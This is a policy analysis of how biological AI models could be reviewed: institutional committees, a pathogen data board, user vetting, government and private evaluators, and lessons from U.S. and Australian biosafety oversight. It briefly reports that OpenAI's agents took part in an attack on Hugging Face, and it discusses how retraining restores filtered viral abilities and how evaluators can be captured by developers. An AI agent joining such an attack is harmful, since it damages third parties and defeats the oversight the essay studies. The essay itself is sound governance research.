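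The 2024 policy, which the July 2026 policy replaced, encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models "directly enabling" the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. This advice applied regardless of who funded the research. The institution would assess the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. The July 2026 policy has no equivalent advice, so on paper the U.S. government now asks institutions for less review of biological AI than it did in 2024.

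At least one institution, the Van Andel Institute in Michigan, had acted on the advice. Its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), took effect that January and covers how to identify purely computational work of this kind. The institute can keep its rule, although the federal advice that the policy cites is no longer in place.

On November 5, 2026, the White House added a check at a later stage. Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that verify their customers and the sequences they order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

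Screening orders is useful whichever model produced a design, but it can't entirely replace a review of the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used protein-design tools to alter proteins of concern. Existing screening software did not reliably detect the altered versions. Revised software did much better, but the researchers who tested it expected further advances in protein design to require stronger screening tools.

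### Extending institutional review to computation

Universities already review dual-use research, so the least disruptive option is to have the same people review models. The reviewer would usually be the institutional review entity (IRE) rather than the biosafety committee. The 2024 policy encouraged this approach, and Chan and colleagues recommend both institutional and independent review.

The most informative account of the approach in practice comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal weapons laboratory that also does biodefence research. Its representative, Jim Brase, told a National Academies workshop in April 2025 that the laboratory was extending its existing reviews of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens to computational work (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

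Most of Livermore's projects in this area combine computing with experiments, and its staff make daily decisions about releasing data and models, often with other agencies, companies and universities. But Brase said that "we definitely do not have the tools that we need or the policies" to make those decisions consistently and defensibly. If a national laboratory with biologists, computer scientists and security staff on site can't review models consistently, a university committee that meets once a month will probably do worse. Brase was speaking mainly about whether to release results, though, and that was in 2025, so reviewers may have better tests by now.

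He also doubted that institutions could release models gradually. With a biological design system, he said, a person either has access or doesn't, and "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". Laboratory work is different, because a biosafety committee that regrets approving an experiment can stop it.

Speakers at the workshop disagreed about who should be responsible, and raised reasonable objections to nearly every candidate. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, thought researchers shouldn't have to create and run a system of restricted access. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, said that funders were less able to analyse the risks than model developers. Brase expected government funders to look to research institutions for guidance. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist,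 said that researchers know their own work best but often don't recognise its risks. He himself had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined a federal biosecurity advisory board.

The IREs that universities must form by January 2027 may not have the expertise to review biological AI models. The July policy requires members who know the life sciences, but it doesn't require anyone who understands machine learning. A university could add such people, and would need them to assess reliably what a model can do.

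The technical questions are hard even for specialists. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some tests by relying on simple features such as sequence length, so a high score may not show much biological ability. A reviewer would also have to consider what a model could do after someone retrained it. The developers of Evo 2 trained it on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA but left out viruses known to infect people. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

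### A board for pathogen data

Some of the researchers who retrained Evo 2 want reviewers to start with the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
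|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, stability and evasion of tests, in viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in viral families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
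| 4 | Changes that make viruses from likely pandemic families more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to the data inside a secure computing system and could take out only results that somebody had checked.

Unusually, the paper's governance section draws directly on NIH's record with biosafety committees. One lesson is that rules should leave little room for local judgement, so that reviewers treat similar cases the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues object to the federal practice of asking scientists whether they "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. Disagreement among the experts Greene and colleagues tested supports this objection. The July policy's vague definitions left room for local judgement.

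Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor funding their work. They argue that NIH ran much of the oversight and then delegated it to self-regulatory bodies, including biosafety committees and the boards that review research on people. They grant that this protected academic autonomy and reduced political interference, but say it risked giving too much authority to people who weren't objective enough about the research they oversaw. They conclude that "end-to-end self-regulation is likely inappropriate" for AI trained on pathogen data.

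This argument conflates the funder's conflict of interest with the institution's. The proposal would largely deal with NIH's conflict by putting a new board in charge of the rules, but a university would still have a conflict if its own committee continued to do the first review.

Their third lesson comes from privacy rules. NIH employees sit on committees that decide which scientists may see individual people's genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. Appealing is difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Because these reviewers are officials, the example also suggests that replacing local committees with officials could still leave review slow and unaccountable.

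Finally, they want the rules to bind all scientists, not only those with government funding.

To put these lessons into practice, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specifying which viral families, measured properties and quantities of data belong at each level, and would revise them regularly. The review would then work like this:

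1. Before collecting any data, the investigator decides which level it belongs to, ideally with a simple tool that the Board provides.
2. An institutional or regional committee that knows the rules well reviews the decision by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The Board, or some of its members, reviews the more worrying types of experiment itself.
4. A scientist or committee that disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

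Congress would also pay for a secure computing platform so that small laboratories could comply, and users' fees could support its running costs.

If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that NIH write the first version of the rules, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. They don't want NIH to run the system alone in the long term, but this may be hard to avoid, since Congress never created a regulator to take over from it in the 1970s.

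The proposal criticizes the committee system but keeps much of it. An investigator still makes the first decision, and a local committee may still check it. Clear rules would make a wrong decision easier to spot, but the paper doesn't propose random audits or any other way to find undeclared data. A regional committee could help with the university's conflict of interest, since most members could come from outside the university.

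It would also not restrict data that is already public. The levels rest on the assumption that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for giving models dangerous abilities, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If more models can do that, the Board would have to redraw the levels. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then matters more.

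### Institutions that vouch for users

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, doubt that anyone can reliably tell from a protein design whether the protein would be dangerous. They would instead check the person requesting the design, much as banks must verify their customers to prevent money laundering.

A researcher who wanted to use a biological model would apply through a university, company or other research institution. The institution would confirm who the researcher was and whether the planned use was legitimate, and check government lists of sanctioned people and organisations. The company or laboratory hosting the model would decide which institutions to trust. Someone without an affiliation would need an institution to sponsor them.

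The host would then monitor how people used the model. If a scientist who had said she was developing an influenza vaccine generated sequences resembling viral proteins, the software would flag them, but a reviewer would probably let her continue. The same sequences would prompt a closer look if they came from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. The host would also look for suspicious patterns over time. A person would have to review the evidence before the host cut off anyone's access.

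Biosafety committees are relevant at the first step, when a host decides whether to trust an institution. Feldman and colleagues list having a committee as one sign the host could use, along with federally funded research and a good compliance record. The standard would rise with the model's risk, so a model that designs whole genomes might be available only to institutions that had shown they could oversee such work.

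Having a biosafety committee is weak evidence that an institution's scientists are trustworthy. Some committees have gone years without meeting, and a clinic can hire a company to provide one. Even a good committee only approves projects, and NIH does not ask it to judge whether a scientist is trustworthy. A model host that wanted to use committees as a signal could at least read their posted minutes.

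Feldman and colleagues cite the Select Agent Program as a precedent for relying on institutions. But that program relies on institutions less than the basic version of this proposal would, because the Justice Department assesses each person's security risk. Checking names against sanctions lists would miss almost anyone without a record. Feldman and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which a federal agency would vet people who want to use the riskiest models. They consider it the most rigorous option and probably the hardest to set up.

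The main penalty would be losing access. Hosts would share lists of people and institutions they had excluded, so an offender couldn't move to another model. Because a whole institution could lose access, a university would have good reason to vet its staff carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet if it discovered that one of them had misused a model.

The proposal is appealingly practical because hosts could adopt it now, without a new law. But it can't work for a model that anyone can download, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open. Vetting users would do little good until developers stopped releasing such models openly, and many of these developers are academics who value open science.

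### A government reviewer

A government body could review the models directly. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, recommends that federal agencies first agree on which abilities would make a model dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would help set the thresholds for extra review. The White House science office would define a narrow class of computational pathogen research that would need review before funding and again before anyone deployed the resulting model.

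The science office could have written that definition into the July 2026 policy, but the policy left purely computational work largely unrestricted. Rivera did not want heavy controls on every model and thought restricting access was probably unsuitable for the biological models of 2025, partly because academic groups couldn't afford it.

A government reviewer would need a way to choose which models to examine. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an earlier paper by Bloomfield and others, argues that voluntary assessment won't be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and model developers often lack biosecurity expertise. It suggests overseeing only a narrow set of advanced biological models, starting with those trained with very large amounts of computing, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. Rivera thinks computing power is a poor guide to risk, since a specialised model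 can be highly capable after relatively little training. His objection seems right for biology, but his alternative requires good tests of dangerous abilities, which are harder to produce than a count of operations.

CAISI already tests some general AI models. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. These agreements are with individual companies and don't oblige a university that builds a genome model to submit it.

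In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed a policy framework under which developers of the most advanced models would test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Developers would still do the testing themselves, as universities do under NIH's biosafety rules.

### Private evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluation is most advanced for general AI models. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

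OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Both companies therefore have some control over what the public reads. Research institutions also redact their biosafety committees' minutes, but under rules that NIH wrote, whereas the two AI companies agree the terms with their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants continued access may find it hard to refuse a request for delay, so the difference between requesting a delay and having the power to impose one may be smaller than it sounds.

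Evaluators can also depend on the developer for the resources to investigate. METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents took part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could afford that bill themselves, though METR's reliance on OpenAI doesn't show that it went easy on the company.

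These arrangements cover some biological abilities, because general models can now do biology. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, designed proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. But someone who evaluates chatbots may not know how to assess a specialised biological model. Testers can check how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A model that works directly with DNA or protein sequences generally can't infer the user's intent or refuse a request, so a reviewer has to concentrate on its abilities, its training data and who can access it.

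### Accrediting the evaluators

No bill or programme seems to accredit reviewers specifically for biological AI models. The main efforts concern AI in general.

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could meet the commitment by hiring either a strict evaluator or the firm that helped design its safeguards. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

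California has gone furthest towards filling this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law takes effect on January 1 and sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and models. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the developers they assess. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to certify the organisations, Stan reports. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

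SB 813 refers to AI models in general, so a developer of a biological model could perhaps volunteer for an assessment. But the certified organisation might know little virology, because none of the four tasks that McNerney's office lists is specific to biology. A developer that expected a bad result could also choose not to volunteer. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

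The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection within its title on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models. The Congressional Research Service describes three Senate bills more closely related to biology. One would have the standards institute help make biological datasets ready for AI, another would have it develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and a third could add the risks of engineering biology to the next biodefence threat assessment. As described there, none of the three would accredit anyone to review a model.

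The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them. Accredited evaluators may still depend on developers for their income, and paying them through a clearinghouse would address that problem. According to the proposal, safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This fairly describes most private evaluation, though "entirely" is a slight exaggeration given CAISI's agreements.

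An accrediting body would also need to know what a competent evaluation looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. For biological models, an accreditor could start with a narrow criterion, such as whether an evaluator can find out which capabilities a model regains after retraining on viral data its developers left out.

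The November scheme for DNA suppliers is the closest thing to accreditation in this field. It makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology responsible for writing standards and tests for screening suppliers and their equipment. Suppliers can check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences, but evaluators of biological models have no agreed list of dangerous abilities.

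## Does the committees' record count against delegating AI review?

Someone who opposes letting universities or private evaluators review biological AI models could use the committees' record to argue as follows:

1. Delegated review of AI models would share the features that shaped the committees' record.
2. Those features caused the committees' failures, not something temporary or incidental.
3. Similar failures would do at least as much harm with AI models as with laboratory work.
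4. Governments should therefore add safeguards that the committees lacked, or refuse to delegate the review at all.

Adding safeguards makes sense even if the harmful features are merely common, but they would have to be unavoidable to justify refusing to delegate.

### How closely AI reviewers would resemble the committees

Nearly all of the committees' record would apply if a university's committee reviewed the university's own model. The university would gain from publication, and the reviewers would be the scientists' colleagues, reviewing part-time.

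A specialist evaluator that tests models for many developers avoids most of these problems. Its staff review models full time, don't need the developer's senior scientists to vote for their tenure, and can compare one model with many others. Such an evaluator is closer to a commercial biosafety committee, whose clients pay for the review and can hire a different one.

Nobody has shown that commercial committees approve too readily, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that went badly wrong in credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

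AI evaluators may be under more pressure to please their clients than commercial committees are. A company that reviews 1,500 clinical sites loses little if one leaves, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced general models. Many academic groups build biological models, so an evaluator would risk less by offending one of them, but these groups have little money to pay for reviews. A favourable review may also be valuable to the company that receives it. Under a pilot programme in Connecticut, companies that pass an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

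Kalkar and colleagues also report that there are few qualified evaluators, that many of them are developers' staff or contractors, and that they often think about risk the way developers do. Biosafety committees have much the same problem when they fill a community seat with a scientist from another university.

Governments can prevent some of these conflicts. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that an organisation shouldn't sell services to developers and later audit them. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same rule to advice and repairs, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require large developers of frontier models to have yearly outside audits for catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. The auditors must be financially independent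 of the developers, but the law doesn't name a body to approve auditors and would not cover a university's genome model.

Reviewers of biological AI models would also have less guidance than biosafety committees, apart from any difference in incentives. The committees have detailed rules and a federal manual to follow. Chan and colleagues note that model developers have no standard thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Rivera argues that it will remain unclear which biological models need restricted access until security experts define specific threats. Reviewers of these models would therefore have more room for inconsistent or self-serving judgements than the committees do.

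But a model is much easier to review twice than a laboratory. NIH could send the same paperwork to two committees, but it couldn't give each one an identical laboratory to oversee. Two evaluators can run the same tests on identical copies of a model, and a government can compare their reports. This makes a careless evaluator easier to catch than a careless committee, if somebody pays for the second review.

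The comparison with the committees is therefore close for a university that reviews itself. How close it is for an outside evaluator depends mostly on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and whether anyone repeats its work.

### Delegation or neglect

Delegation doesn't explain all of the committees' failures. Private companies escaped review because the rules were a condition of receiving grants. Some committees went years without meeting while NIH collected little more than their membership lists. Several universities changed their practices soon after Edward Hammond requested minutes and NIH clarified its rules. If delegation itself had kept those committees from meeting, clearer guidance probably wouldn't have been enough to change that.

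Money probably mattered too. Universities also use their own committees to review research on people and animals, and those committees are much more likely than biosafety committees to have full-time staff. This shows that a university can delegate review to a committee and still pay for staff to support it, though it isn't evidence that the better-staffed committees make better decisions.

Australia is a useful comparison because its local committees work under a statutory regulator. According to the University of Adelaide's *GMO Dealings*, the university's committee must assess low-risk work before it starts, and the work must take place in a facility that the regulator has certified or approved. The committee must also confirm that exempt work really is exempt, whereas NIH's rules don't specify how an institution should check a scientist's classification.

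Delegation alone does not seem to explain the American failures, since Australia also delegates review to local committees and the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) mostly describes smaller faults. Inspectors visited 128 certified facilities that year, and the office recorded 87 findings of non-compliance at 18 facilities, including 37 about work practices and 33 about the structure of the facilities. The office also found six cases in which organisations had not followed the requirements for low-risk work, the class that local committees assess.

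Some institutions reported themselves. CSIRO, the national science agency, disclosed that it had moved freezers of engineered organisms between maximum-containment facilities without first notifying the regulator. The University of Queensland disclosed that people without the required training had prepared engineered material for disposal, and it could not produce a record of the disposal. The regulator judged that neither case had created additional risk.

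These faults are much less serious than a committee that has never met. But the figures come from the regulator, and only 8 of the 128 inspected facilities were in its high-containment group. The inspections covered buildings and work practices, not whether the committees had judged projects well. The regulator can review a committee's systems, including at an institution's request, but the practice reviews described in the annual report concerned organisations' readiness for licensed work. Riskier projects need a licence from the regulator, so the committees never make the final decision on them.

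Australia is therefore good evidence that local committees can work under routine inspection. It is weaker evidence that inspection makes their decisions better.

Delegation still caused some of the problems in the American committees' record. A university has a stake in the research its committee reviews, however well it funds that committee. Hundreds of committees can also reach different decisions on the same question, whereas a single federal panel would reach one decision even if its experts disagreed.

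Delegation may also lead to neglect. An agency that gives up reviewing projects will tend to lose the staff who understand them, which makes it less able to notice bad reviews. By 1980 NIH no longer routinely saw the details of much of the field's work, and in 2022 it still didn't audit the committees. Its draft biosafety policy could reduce routine contact further. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), institutions would renew their assurances every four years but no longer send NIH an annual membership list.

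Delegation thus created the conflicts of interest and some of the inconsistency, and the lack of checks let both continue. That is a reason to delegate with safeguards rather than refuse to delegate, unless a government is unlikely to keep up the checks, and the American record gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose a biosafety committee wrongly approves a three-year project. It checks the work after the first and second years, with a 50% chance each time of noticing the mistake and stopping the project. The chance that it misses the mistake both times is 25% (0.5 × 0.5). But if the committee wrongly let a university publish a model's weights (the numerical values learned in training, which are needed to run the model), the later checks would come too late. Rivera writes that there are "no effective means of monitoring or controlling" a model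 once it is open, because anyone can copy and modify it.

For this reason, Chan and colleagues say that the decision to release a model determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards. They point out that the European Union nevertheless partly exempts openly released models from its rules for general-purpose AI.

A reviewer who approves a model's release is also approving modified versions that don't exist yet. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that removing viral data before training selectively weakened protein models, but later training cheaply restored the lost ability. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluation to apply only to the version tested, and want a new review after any update. That could work for a company that updates its own chatbot, but someone who privately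 modifies a downloaded model is unlikely to submit it for review.

The risk can grow even if nobody changes the model. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University said at the National Academies workshop in 2025 that later developments can make information high-risk even if it looked low-risk at release.

Laboratory mistakes can be permanent too, since nobody can recall a virus that has escaped and spread. But most wrongly approved experiments never cause an escape, and the committee often has months or years to notice its error. A university has almost no time to correct a mistake after it publishes a model's weights.

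Most biological AI models pose little risk. A diagram from the National Academies workshop placed most computational biology at the low end of concern, with only a small portion clearly in the categories that federal dual-use policy then covered. Reviewing every model as if it were in that portion would waste reviewers' time and delay useful research.

The other objection is that a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Rivera reports that protein designers argued this at a workshop in January 2025, adding that people have to test many designs in the laboratory to find one that works. He agreed that this was true then, but thought better models could soon reduce the testing. Biosafety committees can't be relied on to stop someone from making a dangerous design, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to register the experiment. The main barriers are the skill and equipment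 the work requires, along with screening of DNA orders.

The third premise is therefore false for most biological models and probably true for a few. That makes it very important to correctly identify which models need a full review, and the committee system was weak at this kind of sorting.

### Decades without a known disaster

Defenders of local review can reply that, whatever its faults, it worked. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a moratorium, and Maxine Singer, another molecular biologist, reviewed the history in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). They wrote that scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" without incident and that the technique had caused no documented hazard to public health. No later public disaster is known to have come from the technique, although the origin of COVID-19 remains disputed.

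Institutions have reported hundreds of accidents to NIH since then, so "without incident" is too strong. The narrower claim about public health has held up better.

The absence of a disaster isn't good evidence that the committees worked. Berg and Singer themselves wrote that the scientists who had expected no risk from the modified cells and viruses turned out to be right. If so, there would probably have been no disaster even without review.

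The committees' failures support this explanation. Some institutions' minutes recorded none of the high-containment reviews that Hammond looked for, and the committee at The Institute for Genomic Research did not formally meet for years. None of these institutions is known to have caused a public disaster. If institutions with and without working review both avoided disasters, the absence of disasters doesn't show that review prevented them.

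The number of safe experiments is also less reassuring than it looks. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent experiments with the same chance of disaster, the highest chance that fits the evidence at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* (the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05). For a million experiments, that is 3 in a million. But most recombinant DNA work is routine. If only 1,000 of the million could have started an epidemic, the limit for each of those is 0.3%. A perfect record over 1,000 experiments could not rule out a risk that high, which would be alarming for an experiment that could start an epidemic. The 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has a good count of the dangerous experiments.

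The same history weakens the case against the committees. If the technique was mostly safe, their failures did little damage, and critics can't name a catastrophe that a better committee would have prevented. Neither side can learn much from this history about how local reviewers would handle deliberate misuse or a dangerous technology.

Berg and Singer drew a more useful lesson about timing when they credited officials with adopting strict guidelines at first and relaxing them as knowledge grew. Reviewers of AI models have even more reason to work in that order, because a developer can widen access later but can't take back published weights. Participants in the National Academies workshop similarly suggested that access could start narrow and broaden as people assessed the risks.

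Jim Brase's doubts about gradual release are justified for a model that people can download. But a developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let approved users send requests to the model, if somebody pays for the computers and staff.

### One genome model and three possible reviewers

Suppose a university laboratory has used federal money to train a genome model. The scientists left viruses known to infect people out of the training data, and they want to publish the model's weights. No current federal rule requires a risk review before publication, but the university decides to get one.

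The university's own committee has some members who know virology and some who know the scientists. Probably none has retrained a genome model, and the colleagues most able to help may be working on the project. The university provides the resources for the review, mostly its staff's time. If the university uses its institutional review entity, which need not publish minutes, outsiders might learn of the decision only when the model's weights appear online. No federal agency would routinely check the review.

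The university can stop the release by telling the scientists, whom it employs, not to publish, unless a collaborator elsewhere has a copy. But the university wants the paper, and by then the scientists have finished the work. Michael Imperiale, the Michigan microbiologist, told the National Academies workshop that publication is "way too late in the process" to intervene. He also described a committee at the American Society for Microbiology that examines worrying papers. It had asked for changes, but the society had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. The university's committee would have more influence if it reviewed the plan before training, when the scientists could still easily change the data.

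**A hired evaluator.** A good evaluator could test, under secure conditions, whether further training restores abilities that the scientists tried to leave out of the model. It would need virologists as well as machine learning specialists. The university would have to pay, and the grant probably has no money set aside for this.

The contract would determine what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues would instead require a public statement for every evaluation, covering what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. The full report would go to the developer and to the body that oversees evaluators. Without such a body, nobody would check whether the evaluator had evaluated the model properly.

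The evaluator also has no power to stop the release. A university that disliked the report could ignore it or hire another evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would assign and pay the evaluators, so the university could no longer choose its own. The fees would be on a sliding scale, which a university laboratory would need.

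A federal body could do the review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some general models, and the government could presumably give it information about real threats that a university or private evaluator would not see. It would still have to recruit people who understand genome models. Taxpayers would probably pay at first, though fees could cover part of the cost. *Cost Recovery and Sustainable Funding of the GT Regulatory Scheme*, from Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator, describes a similar move from full government funding to partial user fees, and an extra $6.8 million over four years from July 2026.

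A federal reviewer might publish less than the others if its findings were dangerous. Congress and the courts could check its work, and the scientists could have the same deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues want for decisions about pathogen data.

The center can't currently forbid the release. The agency that funds the laboratory could perhaps make approval a condition of the grant, but that wouldn't bind a similar project with private money. A general power to stop releases would need a statute, and Congress would have to decide when officials could use it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has floated a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a biological weapon that could kill 50 or more people. A genome model that made one difficult step easier might never meet that test, even if its release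 was a mistake. A very low threshold would raise concerns about free expression. Bloomfield and colleagues, who want controls on some pathogen data, say governments should be wary of restricting access for this reason.

No single reviewer here combines expertise, independence and the power to stop the release, but several reviewers could divide the work. The university's committee could sort models using written criteria and quickly clear those that pose little risk. This model would need more attention because its safety depends partly on leaving out data that someone else could put back. A federal body would choose the evaluator, read the full report and decide whether to allow the release, and the university would keep the weights private until then.

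The evaluator might not be able to tell whether the model is dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues think "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a developer can't benefit from withholding information. When a release would be irreversible, that finding should normally delay it. Other scientists could still use the model in the meantime if someone hosted it. Few academic groups could afford to host it, but Rivera recommends that the Department of Energy's national laboratories expand their computing facilities to offer controlled access to high-risk models.

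Delaying a model's publication would achieve little if a laboratory abroad published an equally capable one a month later. It would also be unfair to the scientists if the reviewers had no deadline. Both are reasons to use this process only for the few models that might substantially help an attacker.

### Safeguards for the documented failures

Few people have tested safeguards on AI evaluators, so most of the evidence comes from biosafety and other fields. Kalkar and colleagues borrow two of the more promising checks from forensics and financial auditing. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests to measure staff performance, and some of these tests could be mixed into an AI evaluator's normal workload without the evaluator knowing which cases they were. An oversight body could also re-examine a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints,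 much as the US regulator of financial auditors checks their work.

| Documented failure | Safeguard for AI review | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Committees that never or rarely met | A regular report of every review, which a government office compares with the list of approved reviewers | Fair. Several universities changed their practices after requests for minutes and NIH guidance |
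| Closed records | A public statement for each evaluation, on a fixed template | Little so far. NIH has required institutions to post minutes only since June 2025 |
| Different answers about the same project | Written thresholds, hidden test cases and repeat reviews of the same model | Mixed. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, but shared questions did not bring the experts in Greene and colleagues' study into agreement |
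| Institutions reviewing their own work | An outside evaluator that the developer pays for but doesn't choose | Indirect. Credit ratings show the danger of letting clients choose, but not that assignment fixes it |
| Wrong claims that work is exempt | A second person confirms each claim, and a national body audits a random sample | Untested. The July 2026 policy allows audits of up to 25% of attestations, but there are no results yet |
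| Almost no federal checks | Routine inspection of evaluators and re-examination of their reports | Fair for visible faults. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator recorded 87 findings at 18 facilities in a year. Inspection is worse at finding incidents that an institution hides |
| A penalty too drastic to use often | Power to suspend one type of review or hold one release | Fair. CDC stopped Texas A&M's *Brucella* work first, then all its select agent work |
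| No rules for privately funded work | A statute that applies whoever pays | Good for coverage, as in Australia, Boston and Cambridge. There is no good evidence on whether it reduces accidents |
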